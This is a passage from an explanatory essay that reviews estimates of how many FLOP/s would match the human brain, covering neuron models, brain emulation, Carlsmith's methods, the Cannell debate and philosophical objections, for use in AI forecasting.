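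### Four cases and their effect on a forecast

These theories and experiments leave four possibilities for what happens in the brain, with very different consequences for forecasts that rely on a FLOP/s figure.

| Case | Can an ordinary computer reproduce the process? | Effect on a forecast based on copying the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum effects play no functional role | Yes | None |
| Microtubules do extra processing of an ordinary kind | Yes, at greater cost | A later date |
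| The brain performs quantum computation | Yes in principle, perhaps at an impossible cost | A much later date, or a need for quantum computers |
| The brain uses non-computable physics | No | No date at all |

Most of the evidence suggests that quantum effects have no functional role in neurons. If so, the accuracy of estimates based on synapses depends on other factors.

If microtubules also process information, estimates of the brain's computing power rise enormously. Hameroff and Penrose assume that each of a neuron's 10⁹ tubulins switches between two states 10⁷ times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations per second for one neuron, as many as their conventional estimate gives for the entire brain. With 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 10²⁷. Errors in such estimates usually have a small effect on forecasts, but this difference is much larger. If FLOP/s per dollar doubled every two years, raising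 the target by twelve orders of magnitude, from 10¹⁵ to 10²⁷, would delay the forecast date by about 80 years.

But 10²⁷ is the most that microtubules could do if every tubulin switched at that rate and every switch contributed to computation. Nobody has shown that any of this switching affects behaviour. A fruit fly has about 130,000 neurons, so the same assumptions give it 10²¹ operations per second, thousands of times more than the supercomputer Fugaku. Nothing flies do seems to require that much computation. Carlsmith puts the probability that matching human performance requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%. Even a requirement of 10²¹ FLOP/s would add about 40 years to a forecast that started from 10¹⁵, so a forecaster who takes the possibility seriously should allow for some chance of a long delay.

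Quantum computation is still computation. Hameroff and Penrose describe the Schrödinger phase of their cycle as algorithmic, and an ordinary computer can follow it step by step. But describing *n* two-state particles in superposition can take 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles this is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the brain relied on quantum computation, a forecaster would need to ask when large quantum computers will be available and whether the brain's tasks benefit from them. Quantum computers have a known advantage on certain problems, such as finding the prime factors of large numbers, which people do very badly. Litt and colleagues add that a method that is faster on huge inputs can be slower on small ones. A method that takes 9,000 × *n*⁷ steps is slower than one that takes 2ⁿ steps until *n* exceeds 53.

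Only non-computable physics would put human abilities out of reach of every computer, and it has the least support of the four. None of the experiments tested it. It would be hard to test, because any finite list of outcomes is consistent with some computable rule, and Penrose has not proposed a specific law to check against the data. If the outcomes of collapse are random, as in the current form of the theory, a computer with a source of random numbers can imitate them.

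All these effects on a forecast assume that a machine has to work as the brain does. The assumption is reasonable for someone who plans to simulate a brain in detail, and for a sufficiency claim that rests on such a simulation. It does not support a necessity claim, because a task that neurons perform with the help of microtubules may have a solution without them. The AI systems that now solve FrontierMath's problems run on conventional processors, which engineers designed to keep quantum effects out of the calculation. A machine therefore does not need quantum computation or non-computable physics to solve those problems, however mathematicians' brains solve them. The quantum theories would change a capability forecast only if their supporters could name a task that people can do and that has no practical classical solution. So far they have not identified one that holds up.

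## From 2004: how many operations would do the work of the brain's synapses

Merkle, Kurzweil and others multiplied a count of synaptic events by a number of operations per event, but none of them could measure the second number. Since 2004 researchers have tried to narrow it down by building models of neurons, checking how well each one predicts a neuron's behaviour, and counting the operations needed to run it. A computer that can run an adequate model of every neuron in the brain has enough FLOP/s for the brain's tasks. The results therefore bear on the sufficiency claim but not the necessity claim.

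### What it costs to imitate one neuron

In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (2004), Eugene Izhikevich compared how many floating-point operations (FLOP) different models need to simulate a neuron for one millisecond. Integrate-and-fire, one of the models that needs the fewest, stores a single number for the neuron's voltage. At each step the computer adds the incoming current, lets some of the voltage leak away and compares the result with a threshold. When the voltage reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage. This takes about 5 FLOP per millisecond.

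The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which dates from 1952, follows the ion channels that produce the spike:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

*V* is the voltage, *C* the membrane's capacity to store charge and *I* the incoming current. The three subtracted terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a general leak. Each *g* is the maximum conductance of a type of channel, and each *E* is the voltage at which its current stops. *m*, *h* and *n* describe how far the channels' gates are open, and each has its own equation. The voltage changes so quickly during a spike that Izhikevich allowed for steps of a tenth of a millisecond, at 120 FLOP each.

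Izhikevich's own model replaces the gates with a single variable, *u*, which pulls the voltage back down after a spike:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

When *v* reaches 30 millivolts, the model records a spike, sets *v* to *c* and adds *d* to *u*. With suitable values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the model can fire in bursts or slow its firing during constant input. Simple integrate-and-fire models cannot reproduce many of these patterns.

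| Model | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 5,000 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 13,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1,200 | 1,200,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |

These figures cover only the computation of whether a neuron fires, not the work of its synapses. Models that need little computation can predict firing fairly well. A 2012 review by Richard Naud and Wulfram Gerstner, which Carlsmith cites, found that simplified models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. (Some spikes are unpredictable because a neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same input.) But the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, so the tests left out any processing by the dendrites, where most of a neuron's input arrives.

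### A neuron as a deep network

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure how much the dendrites add. They started from a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal cell, which divides the dendrites into many compartments with their own voltages and channels. They sent random spikes to its 1,278 synapses and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. These networks consist of layers of simple units that each add up weighted inputs and pass the result on. Accurate prediction required five to eight layers. A seven-layer network accounted for about 95% of the variation in the cell body's voltage.

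The NMDA receptors made most of this depth necessary. When the group removed them from the simulated neuron, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough. A magnesium ion blocks an NMDA receptor's channel until the surrounding membrane is already partly excited. The effect of one input therefore depends on which neighbouring synapses have been active over the previous tens of milliseconds, and a simple sum of inputs cannot represent that.

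Carlsmith used an early version of the paper to calculate how much computation the seven-layer network would take. The first layer connects 1,278 inputs over 35 time-steps to 128 channels, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million. With an addition for every multiplication, the total is about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, more than ten thousand times as much as the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes.

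This figure is the computation needed by one network that worked, and according to the paper, a smaller one might do. *The ELM Neuron* (Spieler and colleagues, 2023) later described one, a model with slowly fading internal memories that matches the same simulated cell using fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers. If the computer uses each number about once per millisecond, at two FLOP a time, the whole brain would need around 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the earlier figure. Both networks copied a simulation, and nobody knows how closely it matches a living neuron under natural input.

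Predicting what a neuron does may take far more computation than the neuron contributes to a task. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and his co-authors suggested training a living neuron to recognise handwritten digits, which would test whether a single neuron is as capable as the size of their network implies. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates.

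The structure of dendrites also suggests that they add little computation. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time and now runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested that dendrites mostly apply some simple function to the sum of the inputs on each branch. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and each addition takes one FLOP and each function ten, then treating the neuron as a single point takes 1,000 + 10, or 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches takes 10 × (100 + 10) for the branches and 20 for the cell body, or 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. Because dendrites form a tree, there cannot be more branches than inputs, so the increase is at most about elevenfold.

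The argument has a gap because it counts one FLOP for every input at every time-step, whether or not a spike arrives. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, has about one synaptic event per millisecond. If the computer did work at a synapse only when a spike arrived, updating a hundred branches every millisecond would take far more computation than the synaptic events.

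### How much a synapse stores

The precision of synapses also limits how precise the arithmetic must be. Bartol and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity*, used electron microscope images to reconstruct a small piece of rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory. In a few places, one axon had made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both had received the same signals, so any difference in size showed how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The differences were so small that about 26 distinguishable strengths fitted into the observed range of sizes. Since log₂ 26 is about 4.7, each synapse can store at least 4.7 bits.

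An 8-bit number is therefore precise enough to represent such a synapse, and a standard 32-bit FLOP is much more precise than necessary. If the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each store 4.7 bits, they hold between about 60 and 600 terabytes. This figure measures memory, not how often a computer has to use each number. But memory can be the tighter limit. When Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of the human brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its connections, so his program regenerated them at every time-step.

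### Choosing a level of detail for the whole brain

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated what it would take to simulate an entire human brain in real time at different levels of detail. They use "emulation" to mean a simulation faithful enough to behave as the original brain would.

| What the simulation follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
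| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Chemical concentrations inside cells (the metabolome) | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The estimates span 28 orders of magnitude. If computing power doubled every two years, moving from the first row to the last would take about 186 years, so a forecaster who doesn't know which row is right can't give a date. Sandberg and Bostrom polled the participants at a workshop on emulation, and most placed the necessary detail somewhere between spikes and the metabolome, though people who attend such a workshop are unlikely to be typical of neuroscientists. The individual figures are also rough. Carlsmith notes that the second row is inconsistent with the method used for the others, since 10¹⁵ synapses × 10 FLOP × 1,000 time-steps per second would give 10¹⁹.

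The obvious way to find the right level of detail is to simulate a small nervous system and see how much it needs. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. No simulated worm yet behaves like a real one across a wide range of conditions. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the nervous system's behaviour. *An Integrative Data-Driven Model Simulating C. elegans Brain, Body and Environment Interactions* (Zhao et al., 2024) describes BAAIWorm, a more recent model built by a team in China. It simulates 136 of the neurons in detail, connects them to a virtual body and reproduces one of the worm's many behaviours, its zigzag crawl towards food.

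Computing power does not limit these projects. Simulating the worm's 302 neurons at Hodgkin–Huxley rates takes about 3.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, less than a hundred-thousandth of what a $10,000 processor could do in 2020. But a wiring map shows only which neurons connect, not how strongly, and it leaves out the chemicals that spread between cells and change how they respond. The history of these projects is therefore poor evidence that the usual FLOP/s estimates for brains are too low, and better evidence that nobody can yet confirm those estimates by building an adequate model.

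Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) used a map of the fly's brain to connect more than 125,000 simulated integrate-and-fire neurons. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They also checked predictions by activating neurons in living flies. Given a good map, a neuron model that takes very little computation was enough for this. But the model covers short chains from sensation to movement, and its synapses do not change with experience.

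Larger simulations have matched less of what brains do. In *Simulation and Assimilation of the Digital Human Brain*, Lu and colleagues (2024) simulated up to 86 billion spiking neurons on 14,012 graphics processors. They fitted the model to scans of a human brain and reproduced the slow changes in blood oxygen that the scans recorded while the brain was at rest. The model had at most 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, below the usual estimate of 1,000 to 10,000. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of the entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It represents each neuron's branches and electrical activity in far more detail than Lu's model, but it does not control a mouse or learn a task.

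A simulation can match brain scans or run at full scale without doing the brain's work. Dettmers made this criticism of brain simulations in 2015, and said that a simulated visual system would be informative to forecasters only if it could recognise images. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, reassesses the field since Sandberg and Bostrom's study and treats recording neurons' activity and mapping their connections as separate problems from running the model. More FLOP/s help mainly with running the model.

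### Carlsmith's first method: add up the mechanisms

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his 2020 report and used four methods to estimate how much computation would be enough to match the brain. The first, which he trusts most, adds up the computation needed to model each process by which brain cells affect one another. A process inside a cell matters to a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a model can leave out the other processes.

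| Process | Number | Cost of each | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic transmission | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second | 1 to 100 FLOP | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Firing decisions | 10¹¹ neurons | 100 to 10⁶ FLOP/s | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second | Under 1 to 100 FLOP | Under 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Other signals | Various | Small by comparison | No significant addition |

The lower figure for synaptic transmission covers a single addition. The upper figure starts from an estimate by engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who allowed 40 FLOP for the rise and fall of the current over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith raises this to 100 to leave room for complications such as the randomness of transmitter release. He doubts that the randomness adds much computation, because a computer can generate random numbers with few operations.

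For firing decisions, the lowest figure is based on one very simple operation every 10 milliseconds, such as replacing a negative total with zero, as many artificial neural networks do. The highest is the computation needed to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which he thinks is more than the brain's tasks require. He sees dendrites as the main reason that judgement might be wrong.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns. A Hebbian rule, which changes a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, calculates how each connection contributed to an error, and roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. More elaborate training methods would need far more, but Carlsmith found nobody who argued that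 the brain uses them. Some changes, such as the growth of new synapses, are so rare that even using many FLOP to model each one would add little to the total.

The last row covers signals that do not pass through ordinary synapses. Neuropeptides, small proteins that spread among groups of neurons, act slowly, and a nerve ending may need around 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's other main class of cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but one estimate is that each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. The case for ignoring electrical junctions between neurons is weaker, because a computer may have to update them every millisecond. They add little only if they are at least a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses.

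The first three rows add up to at most 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith gives the rounded range as 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The rows are less independent than they look, because he started from one FLOP per synaptic event and then checked whether a hundred times more would cover the complications he knew of.

The range depends heavily on the assumption that a computer can ignore a synapse until a spike reaches it, which happens only about once every one to ten seconds. Updating 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond instead would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. The assumption is reasonable for the simple models, since nothing happens at their synapses between spikes, and a 2009 IBM simulation of the cortex worked this way. It would fail if synapses did complicated chemical processing between spikes.

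The range could also be far too high. Estimating a graphics processor's capacity by counting its parts would give a similar error. The Nvidia V100, which cost $10,000 in 2020, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, which switch up to about 10⁹ times a second. Counting each switch as one FLOP would give 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip's real capacity is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 200,000 times less, because each FLOP takes many transistors. The brain may likewise use many neurons for one useful step, partly because single neurons are unreliable. One study found that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varied along only about ten dimensions, so a computer might not have to simulate each neuron separately.

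### The other three methods

The second method estimates the computation needed to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole, as Moravec did with the retina. Newer models of the retina need much more computation than his. Two groups trained neural networks to predict the spikes that leave the eye, and Carlsmith estimates that modelling a whole retina this way would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, compared with Moravec's 10⁹ operations per second. Scaling this up by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. The retina estimates differ partly because the networks had to reproduce the spikes themselves, whereas Moravec wanted only to detect edges and movement. The retina also does more than he allowed for.

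Carlsmith also tried the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so keeping up with them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, he assumes that the program does a job that takes up 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, and that fully human performance would take 100 times more computation. The result is:

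10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁶ if the share is 0.01%

Other assumptions give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He acknowledges that he made up the two adjustments. The visual cortex also responds to an animal's movements and expectations, so it may not have a definite share devoted to naming pictures. He compares estimating that share to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces.

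The third method uses the brain's energy supply. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces heat. A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after erasure it has one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow disorder to vanish, so it has to reappear in the surroundings, which takes at least this much energy per bit:

E = kT ln 2

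Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. Body temperature is 310 kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693, so the minimum is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

20 ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second

Sandberg published a higher figure, 1.6 × 10²², in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. He divided the same 20 watts by 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The formula gives that energy with the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm, so he probably mixed up the two. Correcting this lowers his limit by a factor of 2.3, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

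Converting the limit into FLOP/s requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. An ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could perform 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each FLOP erased one bit. It could perform about 10²¹ if each erased eight bits, as an 8-bit operation might, and about 10¹⁹ if each erased as many bits as the multiplier circuits of 2020 did.

None of these is a strict ceiling on the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks, because some calculations erase nothing. Factoring the product of two primes, for example, loses no information but can take an enormous number of FLOP. A computer can in principle do almost any calculation with very few erasures if it keeps enough of a record to run each step backwards. Most of the experts who discussed this with Carlsmith still thought that the brain's tasks need fewer FLOP than the number of bits the brain erases, probably by several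 orders of magnitude. Neurons are warm and noisy, and they waste energy. A 1998 study by Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that they use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum. If that holds across the brain, the brain handles roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits per second, well below the limit set by Landauer's principle. This inefficiency is a stronger reason to doubt very high estimates than Landauer's principle itself.

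The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts used a benchmark that counts how many links in a network a machine can follow each second. The computers it examined followed about 0.0017 links for every FLOP they could perform. AI Impacts put the brain's rate at 1.8 × 10¹³ links per second or more, and dividing that rate by 0.0017 gives about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at the low end. But the computers' ratio depends on how engineers build them, and a brain could have a very different one. Carlsmith did not check these estimates.

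| Method | Basis | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Synapses, neurons and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Function: visual cortex | An image classifier, scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Function: retina | Neural networks that predict spikes, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy limit | 20 watts at 310 kelvins | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Links followed per FLOP in computers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

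### How confident Carlsmith is

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for a computer with suitable software to match human performance. He sees a less than 10% chance that this would require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These probabilities are his personal judgments, based on calculations he describes as back-of-the-envelope.

The experts who helped him are not a representative sample, since they had to be willing to talk about the question. Many were also recommended by other experts or already connected with his employer, which he thinks may have biased the sample towards low figures. He is a philosopher by training and relied partly on their intuitions. Several told him that scientists' views on how much detail matters depend on the tradition they were trained in. Some start from simple models and want proof that something important is missing, while others start from the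 cell's full complexity and want proof before leaving anything out. The evidence is too weak to change either side's view much, so two well-informed people can reach very different estimates.

His figures also assume adequate memory and communication. A processor can have enough FLOP/s and still have too little memory to hold a model of a brain's synapses. The V100 came within a factor of ten of his central estimate, but it had at most 32 gigabytes of memory, about one two-thousandth of the lowest figure for storing the brain's synapses at 4.7 bits each. A program that does the same tasks with fewer stored numbers would avoid the problem.

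### Dettmers's case for 10²¹

The machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers had reached a much higher figure in *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, a 2015 blog post. He argued that Kurzweil's estimate relied on outdated neuroscience, and in particular that it ignored dendritic spikes. These are electrical pulses that start within a dendrite and can strengthen the signals on neighbouring branches. He concluded that a single neuron resembles a convolutional network, the kind of layered program that recognises images, and costed it accordingly:

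8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 10²¹ FLOP/s

The formula takes 86 billion neurons at 200 time-steps per second. For each neuron, it multiplies 10,000 synapses over five recent time-steps by 250 dendritic branches, also over five time-steps. Dettmers called the result a lower bound because it leaves out the proteins and genes that also process information in the cell. He used it to argue that a technological singularity, or runaway growth of machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

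The weak point is the multiplication of synapses by branches, which requires a separate calculation for every pair even though nearly all the synapses paired with a given branch lie on other branches. A signal from one branch reaches a distant one only after it has merged with many others, so a program can add up the synapses on each branch and then combine the branches. The number of operations is then closer to the number of synapses plus the number of branches than to their product. The two factors of five are also unnecessary, because a program can store the neuron's current state and update it at each step instead of comparing every recent moment at a synapse with every recent moment at a branch. Most synapses are also inactive in any one time-step, which saves perhaps another factor of ten.

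Together these changes lower the figure about 50,000-fold, so Dettmers's formula gives no reason to believe that the brain's tasks need 10²¹ FLOP/s. The lower figure isn't necessarily a good estimate either, because the proteins and genes he left out may matter. Beniaguev's network is better evidence for a figure around 10²¹ FLOP/s, but the smaller network that Spieler's group found has weakened that evidence.

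Even Dettmers's figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s is less remote than it seemed in 2015. Nvidia's H100 processor, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so a million of them would reach that figure, and the largest AI data centres already contain hundreds of thousands of comparable or faster chips. One H100 matches Carlsmith's central estimate. If he is right, computers have had enough raw speed for years, and anyone who still places human-level performance in the future has to attribute the delay to memory, software or the cost of training.

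## 2016 to 2023: whether giving the brain a FLOP/s figure is a category error

Some critics deny that a processor's FLOP/s can be compared with any figure for the brain. They argue that FLOP/s measures what a whole machine delivers, whereas synaptic events are steps inside a process. Others say that the brain is not a computer. The philosopher John Searle had earlier argued that whether anything computes depends on how an observer chooses to describe it.

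### What a FLOP/s rating measures

The dispute over units grew out of Jacob Cannell's 2022 argument that the brain is near the physical limits of efficiency for a learning machine. Cannell writes about brains and AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. According to the summary in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he argued that no ordinary design could do much better than the brain on speed, energy use or memory bandwidth without doing worse on one of the others. Cannell inferred that a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. Another forum member offered $250 to anyone who checked the argument, and Cannell offered to match it.

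In the discussion that followed, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell treated a spike at a synapse as equivalent to reading a stored connection strength, or weight, in an artificial neural network, doing a low-precision multiplication and addition with it, and writing back an updated value. He estimated that the brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ of these synaptic operations per second.

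A forum member who writes as Max H replied that this total and a FLOP/s rating are different kinds of quantity. A chip rated at a million FLOP/s can take any million pairs of numbers that its format allows every second, multiply or add each pair, and return the results. A buyer can test the rating without knowing what happens inside the chip.

The figure of 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second can't be tested as a rate of arithmetic, because nobody can give a brain 10¹⁵ pairs of numbers and collect the answers. A person who takes two minutes to multiply two long decimals on paper performs 1/120, or about 0.008, FLOP/s. That is a valid performance rating but a useless guide to what people can do.

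Max H's main example is a container of gas. Even if simulating its particles in real time provably required at least 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the particles themselves would perform no floating-point operations. They move and collide, and the 10¹⁵ figure describes the computer simulating them. One commenter in the prize discussion likewise accused Cannell of confusing the computation needed to model a synapse with the computation a synapse performs.

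Max H was willing to suppose that synapses are more complex than gas particles and that each does something useful, resembling a multiplication and an addition. But he denied that adding up the work of the parts gives the performance of the whole. For example, a 1980s chip would still be far worse than a modern one even if each of its logic gates used its energy about as well as its design allows.

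An experiment Carlsmith describes lends this some support. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple 1970s microprocessor, in which they could observe and manipulate every transistor. They found patterns in the data, but these did not reveal how the chip organises its processing. Neuroscientists have far less complete records of any brain, so counting synaptic events is unlikely to show how much useful processing a brain does.

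### Cannell's answer: capacity and use are separate

Cannell replied that the same complaint would apply to a processor. Nvidia's A100 can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, but that figure doesn't measure how well a particular program uses them. He claimed that the brain likewise has a capacity of around 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second, and that how much intelligence it gets from them depends on its circuits and what it has learned.

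He was right that a chip's rating is less absolute than Max H's definition suggests. To multiply two tables of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each, a processor performs about 2 billion operations but moves only 3 million numbers to and from memory. It can run near its full rating because it uses each number many times. The brain, by contrast, uses a synapse's weight once per spike. An H100 reads about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from its main memory. If it used each 16-bit weight once, for one multiplication and one addition, it would reach about 3.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or a third of 1% of its rating.

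Specialised chips also weaken the case for requiring that a machine accept arbitrary inputs. Engineers can build a chip that runs only one neural network, with the connections fixed in its circuits. Users could not make it multiply numbers of their choice, but its designers would still have good reason to quote its speed in operations per second, because the figure helps predict how fast the network runs. Cannell thought brains resemble such chips, except that brains can also rewire themselves.

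The comparison fails when a synapse's activity has to be converted into arithmetic operations. The designers of a specialised chip know which circuit does a multiplication and to what precision, but an analyst has to choose which operation to attribute to a synapse, and that choice affects how efficient the synapse appears. Another participant in the discussion doubted that a synapse could be close to the physical limit when it releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules to pass on one spike. Cannell agreed that this would be extremely wasteful if the synapse did only a one-bit operation, but he credited it with something like an 8-bit multiplication, for which he estimated that an analog circuit needs about 100,000 charge carriers.

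Cannell's distinction therefore justifies counting synaptic operations as a capacity in the brain's own units. It does not turn them into FLOP.

### Is the brain a computer at all?

A broader objection reached the public in 2016, when the psychologist Epstein denied in *The empty brain* that brains process information or store memories. He wrote that nobody will ever find a copy of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in a brain. Experientia's *The empty brain* quotes his central claim that computers, unlike organisms, store representations and retrieve them from memory registers. In one of his demonstrations, a student draws a dollar bill from memory, then draws another while looking at a bill. The first drawing is much cruder, which Epstein took as evidence that the student had no stored picture to consult.

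A stored record that leaves out most of the detail would also produce a poor drawing. Artificial neural networks are a clearer counterexample. A language model runs on a computer and can recite a famous poem although none of its files contains the text, because training has adjusted billions of weights so that the right words come out in order. The lack of a stored copy is therefore no evidence that a system does not compute.

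Epstein's baseball example is more useful to forecasters. Epstein argued that a fielder can catch a high ball just by running so that it stays in a constant visual relation to the surroundings, without estimating its speed and angle or calculating where it will land. If so, the task needs less calculation than it seems to, and a robot could follow the same rule. The example counts against the view that people catch by calculating the landing point, but it gives no reason to think that machines cannot catch.

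The psychologist Gary Marcus had argued the opposite a year earlier, in The New York Times' *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*. He wrote that even the circuits behind emotion transmit signals, integrate information and turn inputs into outputs, as computers do. Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) answered Epstein directly, adding that genomes and immune systems seem to process information too. Epstein's claim is false under a definition that broad, but the reply doesn't help measure the brain's speed, since the definition also covers immune systems, which nobody proposes to rate in FLOP/s.

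Cobb (2020), a historian of science, objected instead to picturing the brain as a device that waits for inputs and passes them along in sequence. He argued that the brain is part of a body that acts on the world, and that evolution shaped both together. He has since extended the criticism to AI, saying in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems are not wired like artificial neural networks. The computational neuroscientists in the same article accept the difference and are not troubled by it.

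In early 2022 Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who both work on neural networks and the brain, tried to settle the argument by separating two definitions of "computer". Most people use the word to mean a manufactured device that processes symbols in sequence and keeps them in a separate memory. Brains do not fit this definition. Computer scientists use it to mean any physical system that could compute any computable function, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can follow any program, so by this definition the brain is literally a computer.

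Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, replied that "in principle" leaves out the requirement that matters, that somebody can program the thing. An engineer could in principle assemble a large pile of electronic components into a circuit for any computable function, but the pile is not a computer because it has no machinery for building that circuit from instructions. Likewise, a sufficiently skilled observer might rewire a cat's brain to play chess, but the cat can't do this itself. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield called the brain a computer in the literal sense, but Brette pointed out that Penfield thought a separate mind programmed it.

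Brette also distinguishes a process that follows laws from one that runs an algorithm, meaning a procedure made of definite elementary steps. Planets follow laws of motion, and astronomers can calculate their positions step by step, but the planets do not carry out those steps. He says the same of neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how a neuron's voltage changes continuously, and a computer has to divide that change into steps to calculate it.

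A neuron has no FLOP/s figure of its own, because the figure depends on the method of calculation and the error the modeller will tolerate as well as on the neuron. For example, a modeller who halves Izhikevich's time step for these equations to gain accuracy needs 2.4 million FLOP/s instead of 1.2 million, even though the neuron is the same.

For a forecaster, Richards and Lillicrap were mostly right that the dispute is about words. Neither of their definitions mentions speed. The person with pencil and paper qualifies as a computer at 0.008 FLOP/s, so showing that the brain is literally a computer would not define its FLOP/s figure. Brette grants that algorithms can simulate the Hodgkin–Huxley model, and an estimate based on simulation requires nothing more of the model. He adds, citing Dreyfus among others, that algorithms may not capture all behaviour. That would limit machines if someone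 could show it, but it does not follow from the claim that the brain is not programmable.

### Does computation depend on the observer?

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued that computation, unlike mass, depends on an observer's interpretation. A voltage in a circuit counts as a 0 or a 1 only because someone has decided to treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1. If observers can assign these meanings freely, almost anything runs almost any program. Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in its molecules' movements had the same structure as the program.

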